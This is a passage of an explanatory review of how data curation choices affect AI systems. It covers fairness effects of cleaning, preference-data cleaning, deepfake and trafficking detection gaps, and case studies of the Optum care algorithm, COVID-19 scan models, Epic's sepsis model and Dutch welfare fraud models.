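Cleaning usually maintained or improved accuracy, but it worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it, so a team that checked only accuracy could miss the harm. Predictive parity improved more often than it worsened, so two auditors using different fairness metrics could reach opposite conclusions about the same cleaning step. The results also depended on how the groups were defined. When Guha and colleagues compared people disadvantaged in two ways with people advantaged in both,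 such as Black women with white men, cleaning missing values tended to improve fairness.

Replacing outliers usually reduced accuracy and had little effect on fairness. Reversing suspicious labels improved accuracy in most cases and tended to improve equal opportunity while making predictive parity worse.

The design is not a simple before-and-after comparison. Many models cannot handle empty cells, so for the "uncleaned" version of the missing-value test, the researchers deleted incomplete rows from the training data and filled in the gaps in the test data. The table thus compares two ways of handling missing values. The researchers also prepared each model's test data to match its training data, so in the outlier comparison both changed. No verified version of the five datasets exists, so nobody could check whether the cleaning had restored the true values.

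### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Developers often train language models on preference data, in which each item contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean such data. Some methods check the labels with another language model, some use reward models (programs that give better answers higher scores) and some select data by other signs of quality, such as prompt complexity. For each of four public datasets, the researchers cleaned the data, trained Llama3-8B on the result and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

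The best method had six reward models vote on each label and removed the item if more than half of them preferred the rejected answer. It was the only method that improved the average reward on all four datasets. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, the model scored lower than one trained on the original data in 30 of 52 results. That is a poor record for cleaning, especially since the researchers had picked the best-performing settings for several methods.

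The results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful answers, varied the most:

| Treatment of the data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.318 |
| Remove items that a majority of reward models rejected | 8.478 |
| Reverse the labels of those same items | 3.179 |
| Remove only the items that all six reward models rejected | 3.273 |

The first two cleaning treatments start from the same list of suspicious items. Yeh and Li offer a reasonable explanation for the difference. They examined 50 flagged items from another of the datasets and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

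The last row is much harder to explain. Any item that all six reward models rejected was also rejected by a majority, so this treatment removed only a subset of the items that majority voting removed. It would be strange if removing the clearest mistakes badly harmed the model while removing those and many more improved it. The cleaned model also won or tied 52.5% of its comparisons with the uncleaned model, which doesn't show a collapse. The training run or the reward score may have been unstable. The main results give no error ranges, so a single extreme figure is less reliable than a pattern across datasets.

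Even the win-tie rate can mislead, because it counts ties as successes. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% has a win-tie rate of 60% but is still the weaker model.

Majority-vote removal was the most dependable method, but it did not always help. Yeh and Li tried it with five base models on the four datasets, and the average reward rose in 15 of the 20 cases. It rose for every model on two of the datasets but fell for three of the five models on HelpSteer2. With a different training algorithm on that dataset, the reward dropped from 6.920 to 4.305.

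Nobody has a ground truth for preference data, so Yeh and Li couldn't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. They also used reward models both to select the data and to score the result, which creates the same circularity that practitioners described in interviews. They reduced this risk by scoring with a different model, and checked their language-model judge against human ratings on 50 items.

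### Cleaning by AI agents

Cleaning is harder still when the program has to decide for itself what is wrong. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (August 2026), Fadlallah tested whether an AI agent could clean a table without a correct version to compare it with, using credit, health and radiation data. For half of the 126 runs, Fadlallah planted 30 to 33 errors in each table, such as missing values, impossible numbers and duplicate rows, along with five unusual but correct values. The other half used the original data. Seven configurations worked on each altered table three times.

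A conventional rule-based program found the planted errors best, with an F1 of 0.561, compared with 0.421 for the best agent. An agent given only the column descriptions and a few sample rows scored 0.013. Adding a statistical summary of the table raised its F1 to 0.307, and letting the agent run its own checks in code raised it to 0.402. Further additions, such as reference documents, made little difference.

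In the best configuration, only 2.8% of the relevant repairs contained the correct value, and in the other six none did. Finding an error and fixing it require different information. An age of 430 is clearly wrong, but the table may not show whether the person is 43 or 30. The most cautious agent made no repairs in these tests, so it damaged no good data but left every planted error in place.

All the agents used gpt-oss-20b, a small model far weaker than the best systems of 2026, so stronger agents may well find more errors. Even a stronger model would have trouble recovering a value that appears nowhere in the records. The planted errors also suited the rule-based program, since missing cells and duplicates are what such programs are designed to detect. Fadlallah did not train a model on the cleaned tables, so the study measures the quality of the cleaning but not its effect on later predictions.

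### How often these choices matter in use

The experiments provide direct evidence, which the interviews could not, that a data decision can change a model's behaviour when other things stay nearly the same. The change is sometimes large, but its direction is hard to predict, since the same cleaning step can help one dataset and harm another, or improve one measure of fairness and worsen a second. A team therefore can't rely on past results to make the right choice and has to test the main alternatives on its own data, with the measure that matters for its use.

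These experiments do not show how often data decisions cause harm. The researchers often chose material in which an effect was likely, such as tweets that people had already argued over or dogs that might or might not count as large. Nearly half of the comparisons for missing values showed no significant change in fairness. Most of the experiments also ended with a test score, whereas a data cascade continues through people's later decisions.

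To estimate how often curation choices matter in practice, researchers would have to draw a random sample of deployed systems, obtain the raw data and rerun each system with other choices its developers could reasonably have made. They would then count how many real decisions changed, such as patient referrals or loan refusals. Investigations of failures can't provide this estimate because they only cover systems already known to have gone wrong.

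## Detection gaps in deepfake and trafficking systems

A detector is a program that sorts material into groups, such as fake and real videos, or suspicious and ordinary advertisements. It has a detection gap when it misses a certain kind of harm in use but still has a high test score. Gaps can arise when neither the training data nor the test data contain that harm, or when curators use labelling rules such as counting every disputed case as harmless. The first cause is common in research on deepfakes, which are images, video or speech generated or altered with AI to seem real. The second appears in systems that search online advertisements for signs of human trafficking.

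### What deepfake researchers study

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers are still preparing for the fake videos of politicians and celebrities that people feared between 2017 and 2019. Raza sorted 438 papers published from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of these, 389 were on detection, and the other 49, such as surveys and work on watermarks, fitted no category. Raza also classified 13 widely used benchmarks, the shared datasets researchers use to compare detectors.

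| Threat | Papers (of 389) | Benchmarks (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking heads of public figures | 276 (71.0%) | 10 |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 (28.5%) | 3 |
| Intimate images of private people, made by peers | 1 | 0 |
| Material spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0 |

The 111 voice papers help fraud victims less than one might expect from so many, because nearly all of them test detection on finished recordings. Someone who hears a relative's cloned voice asking for money needs a warning within seconds, and the detector has to work on sound that the phone line has distorted.

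Raza found that most of the observed harm occurs in areas with little research. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK organisation that assesses child sexual abuse material, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, deepfakes of pupils and teachers affected more than 500 schools in 2024. A finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were synthetic. In contrast, Raza found no documented case of a fake video changing the result of a major national election in 2024.

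This position paper argues for a change of priorities, and its figures are rough. The harm data come from police complaints, hotline reports, surveys and news stories, which can't be added together. The foundation's count also depends on what its analysts find. Strangers as well as classmates may have made the videos.

The paper counts also have problems, because Raza used a program that matched keywords in titles and abstracts, and nobody checked a sample by hand. A paper tested mainly on a well-known face dataset counts as research on public figures, even if it was meant to protect anyone whose face is swapped. The 71% therefore partly measures which data researchers used. Even the benchmarks fit the label loosely, since Raza's list describes three of the ten as showing actors and another three as collections of still images. When two categories tied, the program chose the rarer one, and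 Raza estimates that the public-figure share would still be about half if every doubtful paper were moved out. That estimate doesn't account for misclassified papers that weren't counted as doubtful.

Raza acknowledges that the search found few papers from conferences on security and human–computer interaction. The appendix's list of accepted venues omits CHI and FAccT, where research on victims of intimate deepfakes is likely to appear, so the count of one paper on this subject is probably too low. But the search would have had to miss about 275 such papers for the two subjects to have equal counts, so the imbalance is probably real.

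It is less certain that this imbalance makes detectors fail. The software that swaps a politician's face can also swap a classmate's, so a detector trained on celebrities might work for both. Raza looked for papers that trained a detector on the standard face benchmarks and tested it on peer-made intimate images, live calls or messaging apps, and found none. A video detector can't catch a phone scam, because there is no picture to examine, but the research Raza collected doesn't show whether a detector trained on those benchmarks would work on intimate images.

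### Why the imbalance has lasted

One of the three causes Raza proposes is that researchers inherit their benchmarks. FaceForensics++, released in 2019, tested whether models could identify altered videos of faces, and later benchmarks mostly kept that format. A student who uses such a benchmark gets a familiar metric and earlier results to beat, while one who collects scam calls has to persuade reviewers that the data, the metric and the comparison all make sense.

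Another cause is that data are scarce for some of the most serious harms, because some material can't legally be collected or shared. Researchers can't build a collection of AI-generated child abuse images, and they can't publish intimate images of adults the way they publish face videos. Phone companies and police hold the recordings of scam calls.

Raza also blames media attention. One fake video of a head of state can lead to international news coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals, while thousands of private cases may appear only as a figure in an annual report.

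All three explanations are plausible, but Raza does not test them. The lack of research on live calls suggests that the law is only part of the reason, because volunteers could lawfully record staged scam calls. Raza also suggests testing detectors for intimate images on pictures of consenting adults, so some research is possible there too. Researchers could separate the other two causes by checking whether papers on a threat become more common after a new benchmark or after a scandal.

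### Detectors and the fakes people share

Detectors also struggle with fakes of public figures. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. People had flagged this material as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The researchers ran nine open-source detectors on it and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the data in the detectors' original publications. The first two columns below are averages over three detectors, calculated from the published scores. All figures are areas under the curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

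| | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open-source detector after further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that deepfake detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match their table, but the video scores in it imply a fall of 41%. All of these percentages understate the decline because random guessing already scores 0.5. The video detectors' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.55, so they lost nearly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing.

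For the third column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. All three audio detectors then scored at least 0.88, so their earlier failure probably came largely from their training data. Two of the three image detectors hardly improved, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from.

Chandra and colleagues removed images and videos without a realistic face from this benchmark, so it would not include a fake picture of an empty burning building. They also removed items their labellers could not decide on, which probably made the test easier than real checking work. But people tend to submit material they find hard to judge, so the test may be harder than a random sample of posts. The researchers counted some audio as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which gave commercial tools an advantage in that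 category.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later tested the detection of political deepfakes, using 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media. The best of 15 detectors from universities and a US government programme reached an AUC of 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. The top scores among paid detection tools were 0.96 for images but only 0.78 for video. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.97 for images and 0.85 for video.

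Most of the items were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have labeled 86% of the images and 82% of the videos correctly. None of the three paid video tools was more accurate than that. These results complicate Raza's argument. Detectors performed poorly on a well-studied threat because laboratory fakes differ from the ones people share, and new research on scam calls could have the same problem if it relied on clean studio recordings.

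Some benchmarks may also be poor tests of the skill they are supposed to measure. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added only a simple classifier to unchanged general-purpose models that had not been trained to detect deepfakes. On one video benchmark this reached an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that a high score may not show any understanding of forgery. They are right to question such scores, but the experiment can't rule out that a general-purpose model picks up real traces of forgery.

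### Speech datasets built from the same recordings

Researchers often train a deepfake detector on one dataset and test it on another to check whether it works on unfamiliar material. This is a weak check if the two datasets share a source. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues audited 39 datasets in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (June 2026) and found that many took their genuine speech from the same few collections, including VCTK and LibriVox audiobook recordings.

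If two datasets both use audiobook readers as their genuine speakers, a detector could learn that genuine speech sounds like a person reading aloud in a quiet room. It would do well on both datasets but might label a real voicemail from a noisy street as fake. Its result on the second dataset would look like independent confirmation, even though both datasets share the same bias.

Staněk and colleagues could not measure the overlap exactly, because many datasets have no record of which speakers or recordings were used. They also did not train any detectors, so the audit shows a risk of inflated scores but not the size of the effect.

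They also found that only 19 of the 39 datasets reported numbers and labels for both male and female speakers, and that 25 covered a single language. Without such labels, a developer can't easily check whether a detector wrongly flags women more often than men. Accent, age and disability were almost entirely absent from the documentation. A bank that used such a detector to screen callers might learn only from complaints that the detector kept rejecting people with a certain accent.

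### Two experts and 150 advertisements

The labels in trafficking data are in doubt, whereas with deepfakes someone usually knows which items are fake, at least in a laboratory. Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016), in *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*, collected 20,822 listings from Backpage, an American classified advertising website. They kept the 999 that had at least one of 15 features they associated with trafficking, such as advertising several women together. They asked a police officer who specialised in trafficking and a survivor of trafficking to label 150 of these.

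| | Survivor: trafficking | Survivor: not trafficking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: trafficking | 31 | 7 | 38 |
| Officer: not trafficking | 108 | 4 | 112 |
| Total | 139 | 11 | 150 |

The experts agreed on 31 positive and 4 negative advertisements, or 35 of 150, so observed agreement was 0.233. The officer marked 38 of the 150 as trafficking and the survivor 139. If each had handed out that many labels at random, they would have agreed with this probability:

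(38/150 × 139/150) + (112/150 × 11/150) ≈ 0.290

Kappa is therefore (0.233 − 0.290) / (1 − 0.290), or about −0.08, which is slightly worse than chance.

Most of this disagreement comes from how often each expert marked an advertisement as trafficking. Even if the survivor had marked all 38 advertisements that the officer marked, kappa would have been only about 0.05. Different thresholds alone can't explain why the survivor marked a smaller share of the advertisements that the officer considered trafficking (82%) than of those the officer rejected (96%). The two may have been looking for different things, and the labels can't show who was right. The officer may have wanted enough evidence to open a case, while the survivor may have recognised signs that the officer missed or suspected almost everyone.

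Alvari and colleagues merged the two experts' labels by counting an advertisement as positive only if both said yes, which gave 31 positives and 119 negatives. Accepting a yes from either expert would have given 146 positives and 4 negatives. Under the stricter rule, they trained their program to treat as harmless 108 advertisements that the survivor had identified as trafficking.

The choice of negatives greatly changed the results. With the 119 negatives, two versions of the program flagged 145 and 188 of the 849 unlabelled advertisements. When Alvari and colleagues used only the 4 negatives on which both experts agreed, the two versions flagged 848 and 849. Four examples were almost certainly too few for the program to learn what a harmless advertisement looks like.

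The experts then checked the advertisements flagged by the two main versions and confirmed 134 of 145 (92%) for one and 170 of 188 (90%) for the other. Both rates are slightly below the 93% of the original 150 advertisements that the survivor had already marked. Alvari and colleagues do not explain how they combined the experts' answers at this stage. If one expert's yes was enough to confirm an advertisement, the program may have done no better than picking advertisements at random from the filtered set.

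The experts did not check any advertisements the program had passed over, so the study can't show how many cases the program missed. They also never saw the 19,823 listings the researchers had filtered out at the start. The study could not have found a trafficking victim whose advertisement had none of the 15 features.

### Signs that have innocent explanations

Many features used as signs of trafficking also occur when nobody is being exploited. Two sex workers might advertise together because they share a flat and feel safer with company. An employer might offer housing to foreign workers to control them, or because the workers don't yet have anywhere to live. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, who found in interviews that anti-trafficking practitioners disagree about what responsible work requires, cite research showing such overlaps in escort and job advertisements. In one of these studies, *"Spotting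 the signs" of trafficking recruitment online* (2019), Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg checked 430 advertisements on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad.

An overlap matters most when trafficking is rare among the advertisements. Suppose 200 of 10,000 advertisements involve trafficking, and a feature appears in 60% of those and 20% of the others. The feature would flag 120 trafficking advertisements and miss 80. It would also flag 1,960 others, so about 94% of the flagged advertisements would be false alarms. Police who acted on the feature alone would mostly investigate people who were not being trafficked.

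To learn which features are useful, researchers need advertisements from both trafficking and non-trafficking cases. Lugo-Graulich, Meyer and colleagues tested 27 indicators on more than 1,600 advertisements, according to the US National Institute of Justice. In *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (2022), they found that four indicators significantly predicted trafficking. Several others that police commonly used either had no significant link to trafficking or were more strongly associated with sex work that did not involve it. In *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification* (2024), the team reported that looking young and using certain language did not necessarily predict trafficking either.

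The later study used cases with known outcomes, which are much better evidence than an expert's impression of an advertisement. However, a case has a known outcome only if somebody investigated it. If police rarely look into a certain kind of trafficking, its signs may be missing from this research too.

### Separating choice from law, cost and a changing threat

Curators can fairly be blamed for only some detection gaps. One way to identify these is to ask whether another team, working at the same time under the same laws and with the same budget, could have avoided the gap.

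Alvari and colleagues could have avoided part of their detection gap with little extra work. They already had both experts' labels and could have trained one version of the program on each set. Having the experts review a small random sample of the discarded listings would have taken only a little more of their limited time. The dependence of speech datasets on a few collections is harder to avoid because reusing existing recordings saves money, but documenting which ones a team used takes little work.

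Cost was a larger obstacle for Memex, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built search tools for trafficking investigators. Police supplied advertisements from known or suspected cases (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, *Always Lurking*, 2017). Expert labels for harmless advertisements were expensive and scarce, so the team picked groups of advertisements at random and assumed they were harmless. The police advertisements came from places where police had shared cases, while the random ones came from everywhere. A model could therefore learn to recognise those places instead of trafficking, and overlook victims elsewhere.

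The team could reduce this bias by choosing negatives from similar places and websites, so cost explains the shortage of labels but not every later decision. Investigators asked for specific clues instead of a single risk score, and the team began adding them to a search system that more than 200 agencies used. A tool with serious gaps can still be useful to people who check its results, as Hundman and colleagues report that Memex tools contributed to at least three prosecutions.

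When the law keeps child abuse images out of a dataset, a research team can't fill the gap by working harder or spending more. Laws can also change which data exist. Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, and the National Institute of Justice lists the shutdown of Backpage among the new challenges for investigators since then. A detector trained on Backpage data would have to work on other sites, where people may write advertisements differently.

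Sometimes the data a detector needs does not exist when its training set is curated. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019, on videos from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Speech detectors have the same difficulty, and King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls fakes made by a completely new method a fundamental problem.

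Curators who have newer examples still have to choose among them. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector three times, each time on videos from a different new generator, and tested it on scenes it had not trained on. The version trained on the 2019 data had an average AUC of 0.76. Retraining raised this to 0.82 with one generator, left it almost unchanged at 0.77 with another and lowered it to 0.72 with the third. Each training set had only 71 real clips, and the results have no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a team could not count on closing the gap simply by replacing its old data with newer data.

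## Failures of deployed systems traced to their data

Testing a detector on new material can show that it misses certain fakes, but not what happens when an organisation acts on a bad score. Case reports give better evidence of those consequences. The best-known ones involve a care programme for people with complex illnesses, chest scans for COVID-19, an alarm for sepsis and checks on welfare recipients. Organisations used most of these systems on real people, but the evidence on the COVID-19 models comes from research papers.

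### Cost of care as a proxy for need

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to predict who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Its developer chose medical costs in the coming year as the proxy label for need. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

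This was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already record costs, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

The program would have passed two checks that a careful buyer might run. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

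Obermeyer and colleagues could investigate further because they had medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A program that predicted cost correctly therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

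To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no program has in advance. For a more practical test, they trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label. The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

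| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for less of the total spending, so a health system interested only in expensive patients might still prefer to predict cost.

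The program's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health and cost. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients at the same risk scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Publicly, however, Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use other information to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*.

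Optum was right that doctors had a say, but at this hospital they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from people with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. The study did not measure whether patients who missed out became sicker as a result.

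### Chest scans for COVID-19

In 2020, many research groups tried to build models that could recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. They had few scans from confirmed patients, so they often merged public collections. They also needed scans of people without the disease, and some used images of children. Roberts and colleagues (2021) criticised both practices in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. Both were understandable in an emergency, since the files were ready to use and collecting new ones would have taken time.

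Merging public collections of scans can cause leakage, because the same scan may appear in several collections and end up in both the training and the test data. Using one collection for training and another for testing does not prevent this.

Children's scans cause a different problem. If a test set contained 500 adults with COVID-19 and 500 children without it, a model that only recognised small ribcages could get every scan right. On an adult ward, the same model would diagnose every patient with COVID-19.

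Models with these flaws could do very well on held-out scans, which is the usual check. Roberts and colleagues found the flaws when they reviewed papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. Of the 2,212 studies in their search, 415 passed a first screening and 61 of those passed a quality check. They judged that none of the models in those 61 studies had potential clinical use.

That verdict covers flawed methods as well as biased data, so it does not show how many models would have worked with better datasets. The review also did not measure harm to patients. The clearest consequence was wasted effort at a time when hospitals urgently needed help. Roberts and colleagues listed recommendations and wrote that following them would solve these problems. This seems too confident, because better methods alone could not have supplied the missing scans.

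### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

To train its sepsis prediction model, Epic had to decide which past patients had developed sepsis and when it began. The company counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, described these choices in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI.

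Billing codes and the times of doctors' orders were convenient choices because hospitals already record them, while sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. But billing practices differ between hospitals, and doctors sometimes miss sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model gets information that is available only once someone suspects sepsis.

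Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which suggests a useful model. Before the tool's release, the Food and Drug Administration did not review it and no third party tested it, according to STAT's *Morning Rounds* newsletter (2022).

A thorough outside test appeared in June 2021, about three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model did, however, flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

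Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for alerts, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold can't explain the low area under the curve, which takes every possible threshold into account. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more cases. Epic also objected that the study lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model (Tech Brew, 2021). This is a fairer point about deployment, but it leaves open how many hospitals did that work.

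Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the leakage directly on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They also report that the hospital's alert threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. They changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores included | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
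| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

By this measure, the model was no better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful. The drop may overstate the leakage, though, because an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less information about a patient. The researchers also used each patient's highest score, and patients who never received treatment had more time to reach a high one. They counted blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of suspicion, but doctors can order these for other reasons.

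The Epic sepsis model's performance varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

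Epic began revising the model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The second version uses Sepsis-3, a stricter clinical definition, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. False alarms remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

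Part of the improvement may come from the choice of test labels, because the study tested both versions against Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the new one. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits. They found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (where the new model's area under the curve was 0.89), 3,881 under a public health definition (0.85) and 2,366 under the definition used for hospital quality reports (0.94).

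Sepsis-3 does not fully solve the original problem either. As Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, a patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would still be labelled "no sepsis". More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Welfare checks that became training labels

From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model it had built with help from the consultancy Accenture to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. According to *Methodology*, which the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published with its 2023 investigation, the city trained the model on people it had already investigated, labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The model then used 315 pieces of information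 to score everyone on welfare, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year.

Past investigations were an obvious source of labels, since the city knew the outcome only for people it had checked. But it had chosen some of those people at random and others through anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

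These routes can create a false pattern even if investigators treat everyone fairly. Suppose investigators find violations in 60% of cases that begin with tips and 20% of cases that begin with theme checks. Of 100 women in the data, 80 came from tips and 20 from theme checks. Of 100 men, 20 came from tips and 80 from theme checks. The city would have found violations by 52 women and 28 men. The model would learn to rate women as almost twice as likely to break the rules, although men and women investigated through the same route had identical violation rates.

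Lighthouse found signs that the training data were unrepresentative. About half the people had a "yes" label, compared with 21% in the city's random checks. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset would have had about 880, yet age was the model's most important input. In the language column, many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The model flagged people with this code more often than average.

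The model passed few meaningful checks. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means its investigations found violations 50% more often, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have a violation, compared with 21 of every 100 selected at random, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. The source code also included a test for whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex or age or from a particular district, but the city confirmed that it had not used this test.

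Concerns became public in 2021, when government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could lead to biased results, according to a WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Rotterdam paused the model that year. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had also found bias, and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up.

Lighthouse later ran copies of the training data through the model and changed one characteristic at a time. With everyone's Dutch set to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as with everyone's Dutch set to good. Lighthouse did not have the fraud labels, so it could show which people the model was more likely to flag but not whether it made more frequent errors for some groups. Some accounts of the harm go further than this evidence. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic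 Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that the city used the model to deny tens of thousands of people benefits. Lighthouse describes about 1,000 investigations a year, some of which led to cuts, repayment demands or the loss of benefits.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. They report in a summary for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the city found bias in early tests and revised the model, then scrapped it after a trial on real applications still showed some bias, including against women. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post and a weaker source, adds that the city had given some records more weight in training. The early version had unfairly targeted migrants and men, while the later one targeted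 Dutch nationals and women. Changing the weights can alter the balance between groups, but it can't correct a wrong label or add people nobody has checked.

### Which of these cases were cascades

These cases fit the definition of a data cascade to different degrees.

| Case | Did later steps add to the problem? | Time until it became public | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | Possibly, but nobody measured it | At least four years | Poor choice of what to predict |
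| COVID-19 scans | Yes, when groups reused merged data | Within about a year | Cascade in research, with no measured harm to patients |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yes | About three years | Cascade, made worse by deployment without enough local testing |
| Rotterdam | Probably, through retraining | About four years | Probable cascade |
| Amsterdam | No, the city stopped after a pilot | During or after the pilot | Data problem caught before full use |

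The cost label may also have created a feedback loop. A patient left out of the programme may see fewer doctors, cost less the next year and get a low score again. But these programmes reduce some costs and raise others, so the effect could go either way. Without evidence of such a loop, the simpler explanation is that the developer chose the wrong thing to predict.

Epic's case is the clearest example of a data cascade. Labels based on doctors' actions made antibiotics look like a good predictor, which probably helped the model score well in Epic's tests. Hospitals then relied on the model. More thorough local testing could have limited the damage without any change to the training data, so the failure was partly in deployment.

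Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included people the model itself had selected. If the model sent investigators mainly to one group, they would find more violations there and produce more "yes" labels for the next version. Lighthouse did not have the labels from each year, so it could not test whether the bias grew.

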